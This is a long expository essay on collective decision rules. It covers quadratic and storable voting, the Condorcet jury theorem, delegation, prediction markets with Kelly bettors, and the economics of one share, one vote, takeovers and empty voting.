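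With this kind of honesty, even a unanimous group might not get its way. On the two questions above, A has only a 58% chance of winning the first, and B and C have an 81% chance of winning the second. The expected total is about 20.6, barely more than the 20 under majority rule and well below 26.

Gosh and Pivato describe a rule that does much better in *Quadratically Normalized Utilitarian Voting*. Voters state how much they value every option in several decisions, and the rule rescales each person's list to the same overall size, using a quadratic measure much like the sum of squares above. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do. With very high probability, the rule picks the option with the largest weighted sum of values. It uses no money and doesn't assume that money is worth the same to everyone. The weights come from the rescaling, so the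 total reflects each person's priorities rather than how much is at stake for them.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez also tested quadratic voting in their Californian study of storable votes. They recruited 647 people in May 2016 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The four propositions would have allowed bilingual classes in public schools, required the police to report undocumented immigrants, made teachers wait longer for tenure, and required public votes on infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

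Participants first voted for or against each proposition and divided 100 points among the four to show how much each mattered. Casella and Sanchez then assigned them at random to one of two systems. After unusable answers were discarded, 306 people remained in the storable-vote group and 313 in the quadratic group. To encourage people to take the vote seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

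People with storable votes used the simple version with a single bonus vote. For quadratic voting, Casella and Sanchez avoided square roots by offering four kinds of ballot. A person could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5, or one worth 2. These values are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that four credits would give if divided equally among the chosen propositions.

On all four propositions, both systems gave the same result as majority rule. The immigration proposition came closest to changing, failing by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. One election is weak evidence about a voting system, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's answers. They scored each system by its share of the possible gain over random decisions, using the points as a measure of how much people cared. The table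 averages the results over several assumptions about how people use their votes.

| Answers from | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storable-vote group | 71% | 85% | |
| Quadratic group | 94% | | 98% |
| Both groups combined | 89% | 94% | 97% |

We can't tell from the first two rows which system is better, because majority rule happened to do much worse in one group than in the other. The combined figures slightly favour quadratic voting, but none of the differences in average gain within a row is statistically significant. In the combined data, a minority won at least one proposition in 34% of simulations under quadratic voting and 18% under storable votes. Most of the extra minority victories brought only small gains.

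People also used the systems less well than theory recommends. Only 74% gave their bonus vote to the proposition they had rated most important, and 40% of the quadratic group chose the single heavy vote, when 24% should have. In simulations based on how people actually voted, welfare fell in 28% of the cases where storable votes produced a minority victory and in 36% of the cases where quadratic votes did. The quadratic system worked better when Casella and Sanchez added ordinary votes, which also made it more like storable votes. For a short ballot, the bonus vote therefore seems to offer most of the benefit with simpler instructions.

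### Rich and poor voters

When people pay with money, quadratic voting measures willingness to pay, so it favours the rich, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method does. Suppose that satisfaction again grows with the logarithm of wealth, and that one rich person has four times the wealth of each of three poor people. All four care equally about a tax that the poor want and the rich person opposes. If each poor person would pay 10 to get their way, the rich person would pay 40, and so casts four times as many votes as each of them. The tax fails by 4 to 3, although three of the four people want it.

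The damage depends on whether opinions correlate with wealth. If rich and poor people were equally likely to favour the tax, the extra votes of rich people would fall on both sides and largely cancel out in a big electorate. Quadratic voting could still do better than majority rule in that case. But on taxes, benefits and many other questions, opinions correlate with wealth.

A quadratic price makes people buy votes in proportion to their willingness to pay, so the bias in willingness to pay carries over to the votes. Defenders reply that the rising price restrains big spenders, since spending a hundred times as much buys only ten times the votes. But in the example, the rich voter pays sixteen times as much as each poor voter and still wins. The smaller payments in large groups don't help either, because the outcome depends on how many votes people buy relative to each other.

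Eguia and colleagues accept the objection. They don't recommend their rule for choices about ideology in democracies, and consider it more relevant to large groups of firms or shareholders. Giving everyone equal credits removes the influence of wealth, but the votes then no longer show who has more at stake overall.

### Why would anyone turn out?

Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, pointed out how little a rational voter would spend in a large election. If winning is worth $10,000 to a voter and one vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, the formula has the voter buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, with a net gain of the same amount. An ordinary ballot with the same chance of deciding the result would be worth one cent, and neither gain justifies a trip to the polling station.

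People who do turn out therefore have other reasons, such as a sense of duty, which may also affect how many votes they buy. Someone who has travelled to a polling station may well round up to one vote for a dollar, which is 200 times the rational number of votes. If only 1% of voters did this, they would cast about twice as many votes as the other 99% put together, and the rest would have even less reason to calculate how many to buy. The outcome might then resemble one person, one vote, or depend on which groups encourage their members to spend more.

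Kaplow and Kominers also considered a world without civic duty, in which people vote only if their expected gain exceeds the cost of voting. The net gain rises with the square of how much people care, so turnout would too. Voters would also cast votes in proportion to how much they care, so the total would rise with the cube. A group with twice as much at stake per person would cast eight times as many votes as another group of the same size. Kaplow and Kominers regard this as a curiosity, since real elections have far higher turnout than such a model predicts.

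Equal credits answer part of this objection. The chance of deciding the result affects every question alike, so it drops out of the formula. A voter with 100 credits should therefore divide them the same way in an electorate of a hundred or a hundred million. The voter still needs a reason to turn out and think about the division. Experience with such systems is limited. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used one in 2019 to help set priorities for $40 million of spending, but they were a small group of professionals. Lalley and Weyl themselves regard uses in politics and corporate governance as speculative until people have tried the rule on a smaller scale.

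### Sharing the cheap votes

The first votes a person buys are the cheapest, so groups can gain by spreading purchases among their members. In the opening example, B and C together bought 2.5 votes and lost to A's 4.5. If they act as a pair, each counts the other's loss as well as their own, so a vote is worth 5 to either of them and each buys 2.5. The proposal then fails by 5 votes to 4.5, although it would have brought a gain of 40 overall. More generally, a group of *n* people who act together casts *n* times as many votes as its members would separately.

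Colluders can also trade favours across projects. Yu and colleagues studied a programme in which Optimism, a blockchain network, rewards projects that have already proved useful. Selected members divide an allowance of credits among the projects, and in the first round each project's votes were the sum of the square roots of what members gave it. Someone who gives 100 credits to one project adds 10 votes. If two members with different favourites each give 50 credits to both, each project gets 7.07 votes from each member, or 14.1 in all. Each member's favourite then has √2 times as many votes, though neither member has used more credits or opened a second account. In a ring of *n* members, each with a different favourite, the gain would be a factor of √*n*.

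The proof holds everyone else's votes fixed. Because projects share a fixed sum in proportion to their votes, the pair gains slightly less in money than in votes, and the gain in money disappears if everybody joins the ring. With a hundred members who each back a different project, each of the pair's projects would rise from 1% of the money to 1.4%.

Quadratic voting still resists collusion better than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, which lets two people get any result they like for free by exaggerating together. Members of a ring also have a reason to cheat. B would save money by buying 1.5 votes instead of the promised 2.5, and a member of the funding pair would prefer to give all 100 credits to one project. If ballots are secret, the others can't tell who broke the agreement.

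That defence is weaker among friends, party members or colleagues, who may vote for each other's benefit without any agreement to enforce. Kaplow and Kominers expect such loyalties to matter more than deliberate rings. The defence is weaker still where a public ledger records every vote, because partners can check that the others kept the bargain.

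## Do votes, bets and shares pool knowledge in the same way?

Quadratic voting is meant for people who want different things, but members of a group often want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Shareholders voting on a merger, except those with conflicting interests, want a more valuable company and would vote alike if they knew what the merger would do. In such cases, the best rule gives influence to people with good information, who may not be the people who care most or own most.

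The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023, *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*). If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 68% with five and about 98% with 101.

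The theorem depends heavily on voters judging independently. If all 101 voters believe the same newspaper, their majority is only as accurate as the newspaper. Majority voting also lowers accuracy when voters are wrong more often than right. If each voter is independently right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

### How many ordinary voters equal an expert?

When some voters are better informed than others, they should have more votes. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct at the outset. If a voter who is right with probability *p* says yes, the odds of yes are multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 9, and someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule gives each person

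log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

votes and follows the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982.

An expert who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by 9. Five people who are each right 60% of the time, and who all disagree with the expert, multiply the odds against that answer by 1.5 each, or about 7.6 together, so the expert should win. Six of them multiply the odds by about 11.4, so the expert should lose. The corresponding vote weights are the natural logarithms of 9 and 1.5, which give the expert 2.20 votes and each of the others 0.41.

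The other six members add very little to the expert's accuracy, though. A group of seven that follows the expert unless all six others disagree is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. If each member had one vote, the group would be right only 79% of the time.

Token holdings match these weights only if they track voters' accuracy. Holdings of 45, 35 and 20 would be proportional to the best weights if, for example, A, B and C were right about 71%, 67% and 60% of the time. If C were instead right 90% of the time and A and B 60%, C should decide alone. But A and B can outvote C, so the group is right 79% of the time. If A held 51 tokens, A would decide every vote and the group would be right 60% of the time.

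### Dividing a vote

*Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that citizens who know they are less informed can reasonably abstain and leave an election to better-informed voters, although people with moderate expertise keep voting even in very large electorates. If A and B both abstain, C decides and the group is right 90% of the time. But if only A abstains, B outvotes C by 35 tokens to 20, and accuracy falls to 60%.

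Abstaining also wastes what A and B know. *Voting in Shareholders Meetings* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2021) shows how shareholders could use all of their knowledge. In the paper's model, everybody gains if a good proposal passes and loses if a bad one does, in proportion to their shares. Each shareholder has private evidence whose strength nobody else can see. If shareholders can divide their votes as finely as they like, they can cast votes in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that their evidence gives. The option with the most votes is then always the one that the combined evidence favours.

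Suppose nobody's evidence can make them more than 90% sure. C is 90% sure that a proposal is bad and casts all 20 tokens against it. A and B are each 60% sure that it is good, and on the same scale they cast 3.7 tokens each. The proposal fails by 20 to 7.4, which is the right decision because the combined evidence is four to one against it. If everybody had cast all their tokens, it would have passed by 80 to 20.

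A has no reason to cast more, because A would lose money along with the others if a bad proposal passed. In the votes described in earlier sections, people exaggerated because they wanted different results.

Bouton and colleagues proved that a voting rule can always use all the evidence in this way only if votes are fully divisible. It then doesn't matter how many votes each person has, as long as everybody has at least one. With a single divisible vote each, C would cast a whole vote against and A and B would each cast 0.18 of a vote in favour, which gives the same result. When votes come only in whole numbers, one vote per share still does at least as well as one vote per person, even if large shareholders know no more than small ones, because a holder of 45 shares can choose to cast only four.

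These results assume a lot of coordination. Shareholders have to use the same scale, and the model has equilibria in which everybody votes the same way whatever their evidence, because no single shareholder can change the result. In practice, most shareholders also can't divide their votes. According to a later version of the paper, *Shareholders, Managers, and the Informational Efficiency of Voting Mechanisms*, the forms most people vote on only let them cast all their shares one way or abstain with all of them.

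Better voting can also make managers less careful about what they propose. A manager who wants a bad proposal to pass may still drop it for fear of an embarrassing defeat. In some of Bouton and colleagues' cases, shareholders who can't divide their votes are more likely to reject such a proposal, so the manager drops it more often. Shareholders can then be better off than if they could divide their votes.

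### Handing votes to someone who knows more

Another solution is to let people delegate their votes, as many DAOs do. If A and B both delegate to C, the group is right 90% of the time. Dhillon and colleagues studied delegation where some voters want the correct result and others are partisans who want one side to win whatever the facts. They proved that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, even if voters can't tell who is informed and who is partisan.

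But delegation can do harm, because people who delegate stop contributing their own evidence. If 101 people who are each right 60% of the time vote directly, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegate to somebody who is right 75% of the time, the group is right 75% of the time. Dhillon and colleagues found that excessive delegation can be an equilibrium. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which people delegated too much, and the German Pirate Party, where a few celebrities collected large numbers of votes.

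### Voting on a number

*Token Weighted Crowdsourcing* describes a platform that publishes a score for a product's quality. The score is the average of the members' ratings, weighted by tokens, and accurate decisions raise the token's price. Members know how reliable each other's evidence is, but not what it shows.

Suppose everyone expects a score of 50 before looking at the product, and each person's own evidence is as reliable as that expectation. A, B and C each see evidence for 60. If they are honest, each reports 55, halfway between the expectation and the evidence, and the platform publishes 55. But the best estimate is 57.5, because three independent pieces of evidence point to 60 and only one shared expectation points to 50.

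Members who understand the rule adjust their reports to correct for it. In equilibrium, A reports 55.6, B reports 57.1 and C reports 62.5, and the weighted average is exactly 57.5. C reports more than C saw because C's evidence is as good as A's but C has fewer than half as many tokens. When all the members do this, they undo the token weights, and the platform does as well as if it had all the evidence. They could undo equal weights just as easily. The accuracy comes from the members' calculations, and anyone who took C's rating at face value would be misled.

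A single honest member is enough to prevent the best result, and replacing honest members with calculating ones always improves the outcome. If all members are honest and equally well informed, equal weights do better than token weights, and the advantage grows as the holdings become more unequal. For A, B and C the advantage is small. If the average squared error of the prior expectation is set to 1, the error is 0.341 with token weights, 0.333 with equal weights and 0.25 if all three calculate. So most of the loss in this example comes from each person separately leaning towards 50, not from the token weights.

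If some members know more than others, token weights can do better than equal weights, but only if the better-informed members hold more of the tokens. In a two-person example from the paper, token weights do better when the better-informed member has between half and about 88% of the tokens. Below that range that member has too little weight, and above it too much.

In the model, large holders take more trouble to inform themselves because they have more at stake, as supporters of token voting argue. But they would also do so if every member had an equal vote, since they gain more from an accurate score under either rule. Everyone makes less effort than would be best for the group, because each member does all the work of informing themselves but gets only part of the benefit.

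### When a price silences the expert

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas, in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025), studied quadratic voting among people who want the same result but have different information. In their simplest model, two people buy whole votes, and a tie counts as the wrong decision. They compared the quadratic price with a linear one, under which every vote costs 1.

Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, and the correct decision is worth 10 to each of them. If B has already bought one vote and A none, A needs two votes to outvote B. Doing so raises the chance of a correct decision by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 to A. A buys the two votes at the linear price, where they cost 2, but leaves the decision to B at the quadratic price, where they cost 4.

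Under either price, there is also an equilibrium in which A buys the only vote, so the quadratic price allows the group to get stuck at the worse result but doesn't force it to. Benhaim and colleagues found the same whether ties preserve the status quo or a coin toss settles them. The rising price usefully restrains people with strong preferences, but it also restrains people with good information.

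In groups of three, if a majority vote is more accurate than the best-informed member, neither price can do better than giving everybody one vote. In larger groups, both prices discourage participation. As more informed people vote, the chance that one more vote changes the result falls quickly. If stakes and votes per person are limited, the number of people who buy votes therefore stays below a fixed limit, however large the group is. Adding members eventually stops adding voters, so Condorcet's theorem no longer implies that larger groups decide more accurately.

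### A price made of beliefs

In a prediction market, people bet on an event by buying tickets. A yes ticket pays one token if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.60 suggests a 60% chance. How the price combines the traders' beliefs depends on how they bet.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assumed that traders follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's wealth and therefore its long-run growth rate. Under this rule, a trader who thinks the probability of yes is *p*, when the price is a lower *q*, stakes a fraction (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of their wealth on yes.

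They proved that the price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose that A, B and C think the event is 80%, 40% and 50% likely. The price is

0.45 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The arithmetic is the same as in the token lottery, with beliefs in place of ballots. A yes ticket and a no ticket together always pay one token, so a Kelly bettor in effect spends a fraction *p* of their tokens on yes tickets and the rest on no tickets. A spends 36 tokens on yes, B spends 14 and C spends 10, for a total of 60 out of 100. This is a Fisher market with two goods, and it maximises the sum of logarithms that Eisenberg and Gale found.

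After the event, the tokens move.

| | A | B | C | Next price, if beliefs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 35 | 20 | 0.60 |
| If the event happens | 60 | 23.3 | 16.7 | 0.66 |
| If it doesn't | 22.5 | 52.5 | 25 | 0.52 |

Each person ends up with their original tokens multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened and divided by the probability the market gave it. This is Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is as if A, B and C had started with 45%, 35% and 20% chances of being the best forecaster, and the result had changed those chances to 60%, 23.3% and 16.7%.

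Ordinary votes don't update weights this way. After a share vote that turns out badly, A still has 45% of the shares, because the mistake lowers the value of everyone's shares by the same proportion. The owners can change the weights only by trading. A company could give more votes to shareholders with good records, but a shareholder with a bad record could then start again under a new name. A bettor can't recover lost tokens by changing names.

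Votes and bets also combine evidence differently. Suppose that A, B and C each have independent evidence that makes yes 60% likely. The market price is 0.60, but the combined evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, which makes yes 77% likely. The price averages the forecasts as if one of them were correct, while the jury weights assume that each voter has independent evidence. The traders in the model don't use the price to infer what evidence others have. If they did, they would raise their own estimates, and in theory fully rational traders might stop betting.

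Many bettors stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, and Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this reduces their influence on the price in the same proportion. Such a bettor is like a shareholder who casts only four of 45 votes.

### Contracts that settle bets

A similar shift of weight appears in a theorem about joint plans in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017). Critch's example is two parties who build a machine to act for them both, but the theorem also fits a company or a treaty. The parties want different things and have different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. A plan is efficient if no other plan is better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

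If the parties have the same beliefs, an efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights never change. Critch proved that if their beliefs differ, an efficient plan must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what has happened since. A party that predicts well therefore gains weight, just as a good forecaster gains tokens in the betting market.

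Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree to split it equally, each gets 20. If they agree instead that Alice gets all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No plan with fixed weights can give both 27. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, the ratio becomes nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it.

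Alice gains more say about what is likely to happen next, and her preferences also count for more. Critch admits the second effect is a little counterintuitive, but defends it by arguing that both parties would choose this arrangement beforehand. They also have to keep to it afterwards, when the loser would rather not.

A stronger objection is that the bet makes the two of them worse off in total. A shared cake is worth 20 to each of them, or 40 in total, while a whole cake for one person is worth 30 whatever its colour. They accept a combined loss of 10 because each expects to win, and at least one of them must be badly wrong about the odds. The plan is efficient when judged by their separate beliefs, but it doesn't combine those beliefs into a better forecast.

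### Inherited tokens

A price weighted by wealth gives the most influence to rich people, who may have inherited their money, been lucky, or earned it through skills other than forecasting. The betting market does not correct for this at the start. If A inherited 45 tokens, A's opinion makes up 45% of the first price, however little A knows.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that the damage is limited. For any series of events, the market's probability for the whole series is at least a trader's probability for it multiplied by the fraction of the wealth that trader started with. If C started with 20% of the wealth, the market's probability is at least a fifth of C's, even after a thousand events. Otherwise C would own more than all the tokens in the market once those events had happened.

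However, correction can be slow. Suppose an heir starts with 99% of the tokens and always says 50%, while a newcomer with 1% always knows the true probability. If one answer to each question is 90% likely, the newcomer typically overtakes the heir after about 13 bets. If it is only 60% likely, this takes about 230 bets.

Betting can also make traders rich by luck. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of one half. After 15 rounds the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who wrongly believed its probability was about two thirds. They would have lost their advantage in further rounds.

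This correction works only for questions that are settled often and clearly. Companies rarely merge, and if the shareholders reject a merger, nobody finds out what it would have done. For such decisions, a betting market would have little chance to move influence away from an heir who judges badly, and a share vote has no mechanism for doing so.

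## Why do shares carry votes, and what happens when the two are separated?

In a firm with one class of shares, each share carries one vote and an equal part of the profits, so shareholders with more votes lose more from a bad decision. A shareholder who votes for a bad merger keeps the votes but loses money. If A, B and C hold 45, 35 and 20 shares and the merger reduces the firm's value by 10, A loses 4.50, B loses 3.50 and C loses 2. Citizens also suffer from bad policies they voted for, but the size of their loss does not depend on the number of their votes.

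Tying votes to a share of the profits gives large shareholders a reason to vote carefully. It also restrains people who could gain privately from a decision that harms the firm. Suppose someone controls a firm and owns a fraction *s* of its profits. A plan would cost the firm *L* and bring the controller a private gain of *z*, perhaps through a contract with another business the controller owns. The controller bears *sL* of the loss, and so favours the plan if *z* is greater than *sL*. If the plan would cost the firm 10, a controller with 51% of the profits favours it only if the private gain is above 5.10. With 51% of the votes but only 5% of the profits, the controller favours it if the gain is above 0.50.

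One share, one vote reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. If a plan costs the firm 10 and brings its controller 6 personally, the plan wastes 4 overall. But a controller with 51% of the profits bears only 5.10 of the cost, and so still gains 0.90.

The argument also depends on shareholders bearing the results of their decisions. They usually do, because they get whatever the firm has left after paying its lenders, employees and suppliers. But they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a firm owns assets worth 110 and owes its lenders 100, so its shares are worth 10. A gamble has an equal chance of leaving it with assets of 160 or 20. On average the assets would lose 20 in value, but the shares would be worth either 60 or nothing, which averages 30. A, B and C would all vote for the gamble, and the lenders, who have no vote, would lose 40 on average.

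### A rival who is worse for the firm

Most shareholders of a large company own too little of it to make studying its decisions worthwhile, so they leave nearly all decisions to managers. Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, therefore looked for the reason to tie votes to profits by studying takeovers, in which somebody buys enough votes to replace the managers.

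Suppose a firm's shares are worth 100 under its present managers. Under a rival they would be worth 80, but the rival would also gain 8 privately. The takeover would reduce total value from 100 to 88, so it shouldn't happen. But if votes could be sold separately from shares, the rival could buy control cheaply, because no small shareholder expects to change the result and each would sell a vote for any positive price. The rival could buy a majority for a total of 1, say, and make a net gain of 7.

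If votes come only with shares, the rival has to buy half the firm. Those shares would be worth 40 after the takeover, but an offer of 40 would fail. Another investor could offer their present value of 50 and lose nothing, since the shares keep that value if the rival is beaten. So the rival must pay slightly more than 50 for shares that will be worth 40. It would lose just over 10 on the shares to gain 8, so it stays away.

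Now suppose the firm has two classes of shares. Each class gets half the profits, but only one has votes. Someone who owns half of the voting shares then gets only a quarter of the profits.

| What the rival must buy | Part of the profits that comes with it | Price | Worth afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all shares, one class | 50% | 50 | 40 | No takeover; shareholders keep 100 |
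| Half of the voting shares, two classes | 25% | 25 | 20 | Takeover; shareholders end up with 85 |
| Half of the votes, sold without profits | None | Almost 0 | 0 | Takeover; shareholders end up with little more than 80 |

Grossman and Hart proved that one share, one vote makes a harmful takeover more expensive than any other arrangement does, whatever majority the takeover requires. If some votes carry more than a proportional claim on profits, others must carry less, and a rival seeking control buys those first.

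The protection fails against a rival with a private gain of 12, who would accept the loss of 10 and leave the shareholders with 90. Requiring the rival to buy every share would raise the loss to 20, but it would also make good takeovers easy to block. In one of Grossman and Hart's examples, a rival would raise the value of the shares from 50 to 55 and gain 9 privately, while the managers gain 2 from keeping their jobs. If control takes 90% of the votes, the managers can stop the takeover by buying 10%. Because their gain of 2 is spread over so few shares, they can pay a price per share equivalent to 70 for the whole firm, while the rival can pay only 65. Under simple majority, the rival can pay 73 and the managers only 54, so the takeover succeeds.

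### Why founders might separate them anyway

Shareholders can gain from selling votes separately from the right to profits. In another of Grossman and Hart's examples, a rival would raise the value of the shares from 10 to 100 and gain 1.1 privately, while the managers gain 1 privately from staying. With ordinary shares, the managers can't come close to matching an offer of 100, so the rival need not pay more. If votes trade separately, the managers can spend up to 1 on half of the votes. The rival must outbid them, and the shareholders end up with 101.

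Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, found that an entrepreneur who was free to choose would issue one security with all the profits and no votes, and another with all the votes and no profits. They also found that this is never best for society, whereas one share, one vote with simple majority is, under the conditions they set out. The entrepreneur wants to collect as much as possible of a future rival's private gain, and cares about putting the firm in the right hands only as far as that raises the price.

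Both papers deal with classes of shares that a company's charter fixes in advance. Dekel and Wolinsky (2012), in *Buying Shares and/or Votes for Corporate Control*, asked what happens if shareholders can sell the votes on ordinary shares separately. In their model, a rival makes an offer to a very large number of small shareholders, the managers respond with their own offer, and the shareholders decide what to sell and to whom.

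If the two sides can only make open offers for whole shares, the better one wins. In the example above, suppose the managers gain 3 privately from staying. They can pay up to 103 for the whole firm, and the rival can pay up to 88. In a contest for votes alone, the rival can pay up to 8 and the managers up to 3, so the rival can win even though shareholders would lose 20.

The managers can't easily rescue the firm by offering to buy shares. A shareholder who expects the managers to win would rather sell the vote to the rival and keep a share that will be worth its full value. If enough shareholders do this, the rival gets a majority of the votes.

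Dekel and Wolinsky proved that letting shareholders sell their votes separately from their shares never improves the outcome and sometimes makes it worse, whether or not buyers can limit how many shares they will take or make their offers conditional on winning. A bad rival may win, or bad managers may survive. As with the founder, shareholders sometimes make more money when vote sales are allowed, even though the total value is smaller.

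They began by asking why people tend to approve of buying control of a company but not of an election. Their answer is that a buyer of shares takes over the seller's gains and losses along with the vote. For political vote buying to work the same way, a party would have to compensate everyone who sold it a vote for whatever they lost under its policies. The property developer who got two votes for 2 would then have owed B and C another 50.

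### Votes without a stake

Investors can hold votes without an economic stake even in a company with only one class of shares. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called this *empty voting* and catalogued the ways of doing it. One is to borrow shares, hold them on the record date, the day that determines who may vote, and return them afterwards. If the price falls in the meantime, the lender bears the loss. Another is to buy shares along with a contract that pays out if their price falls.

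One of their cases is British Land, a large property company. In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the company but cast more than 9% of the votes at its annual meeting, in favour of breaking it up. Laxey had borrowed about 42 million shares shortly before the record date. It may well have believed that a break-up would benefit all the shareholders, but if it had been wrong, it would have borne only about a ninth of the loss on the shares it voted.

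A voter can also gain from the company's loss. In 2004, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which another drug maker, Mylan, had agreed to buy at a high price. Perry bought nearly 10% of Mylan's shares and hedged against a fall in their price. It could then vote for the purchase and profit from its King shares, even if Mylan was paying too much. The purchase fell through before the vote. Perry later paid $150,000, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle a complaint by the American securities regulator that it had failed to disclose its stake in Mylan.

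American law allows some buying of shareholders' votes. In 1982 a Delaware court held that the practice is illegal only if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders.

Borrowed votes are very cheap. According to Dekel and Wolinsky, a 2007 study by Susan Christoffersen and colleagues found that American investors borrow shares to vote them, and that the average vote costs nothing. Later studies found that the price rises slightly around important votes. Across three studies, the average cost of a vote in the lending market was 0.02% of the share price, or one cent on a $50 share.

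There are two explanations for the low price, and they point to opposite conclusions. Small shareholders may sell their votes for almost nothing because they know those votes won't decide anything, as B and C did with the developer. Or shareholders who know little may be happy for somebody better informed to vote in their place, so the sale works like the delegation that DAOs allow. Schouten, in *The Mechanisms of Voting Efficiency* (2010), takes the second possibility seriously. He compares vote buying to arbitrage, in which traders correct wrong prices by trading, because both can give more influence to people with better information. But he also says that voting works only if shareholders vote for the common interest, and empty voters have less reason to do so. The price doesn't show which explanation applies, because an informed friend and a competitor who wants to ruin the firm would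 both pay close to zero.

### Selling instead of voting

Votes usually pass to the buyer when shares are sold, and many shareholders sell when they dislike a decision. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of response "exit", and called trying to change the decision, for example by voting, "voice". Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who wrote a standard defence of American company law, even claimed that shareholders' interests "are protected not by voting, but by the market for stock". A citizen on the losing side of an election can vote again next time or emigrate, but can't sell their citizenship.

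Shareholders can avoid a loss by selling only if the buyers don't expect it too. Suppose C thinks a merger will ruin the firm but most investors think it will do well. C can sell at a good price and lose nothing, even if C turns out to be right. But if everybody can see that the merger will reduce the firm's value from 100 to 80, the price of C's 20 shares falls from 20 to 16 as soon as the result is known, and C can't recover the 4 by selling.

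Selling also changes who votes next time. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) studies shareholders who trade before they vote and who disagree about what the firm should do. For example, a firm might have to choose between a long-term and a short-term plan. Patient investors value a share at 100 under the long-term plan and 80 under the short-term one, while impatient investors value it at 90 and 95.

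If everyone expects the long-term plan to win, patient investors will pay the most for shares, so they buy them and then vote for the long-term plan. If everyone expects the short-term plan to win, impatient investors buy the shares and vote for the short-term plan. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so two identical firms could end up with different owners and different plans. The short-term outcome is worse because each share is worth 95 to its owner instead of 100, but no single investor can change it.

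Levit and colleagues also found that easier trading can make shareholders worse off when they vote on the firm's plan. If a board chose the plan, easier trading would only help, because shares would move to the people who valued them most. When shareholders vote, it can also leave the firm with more extreme owners, whose choices hurt both the moderate owners who remain and those who sell.

The share price is also not a reliable guide to whether a vote went well, because it depends on the shareholder who values the shares least and is only just willing to keep them. Suppose three people own one share each and value it at 130, 115 and 100, and a decision changes these values to 140, 117 and 96. The price falls from 100 to 96, although the owners together gain 8. Economists who judge shareholder votes by how the price reacts could therefore conclude that a decision was harmful when it benefited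 the owners overall.

### What is a vote worth?

Researchers have estimated the price of a vote in several ways, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) reviews 40 studies, some of which used more than one method.

| Method | Average value of the vote, as a percentage of the share price | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra price paid for voting shares when someone bids for a company with two classes | 42.16 | 5 |
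| Price of voting shares compared with non-voting or low-vote shares | 22.68 | 23 |
| Extra price paid for a large block of shares | 20.27 | 6 |
| Fall in the share price just after the record date | 0.75 | 2 |
| Share price compared with a voteless copy built from options | 0.20 | 5 |
| Fee for borrowing a share to vote it | 0.02 | 3 |

Part of the gap arises because the last three methods measure the value of a vote over a year or less, often for a single meeting, while the first three cover every future meeting. A borrowed vote also comes without a claim on profits, and small shareholders sell it for almost nothing. Someone who wants many votes that come with shares must buy the shares from people who value them, and pay more for each additional lot.

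The price of one more vote can also be very different from the value of all the votes someone holds. If A's 51 shares already decide every result, a fifty-second vote is worth nothing to A. In Levit and colleagues' model, a large shareholder can reach this point well short of a majority if the other shareholders are split between people who want more than the large shareholder does and people who want less, because the large shareholder's view then decides the result. Further votes change nothing, so they have no market value. A low price for votes may therefore be a sign that somebody already has a lot of influence.

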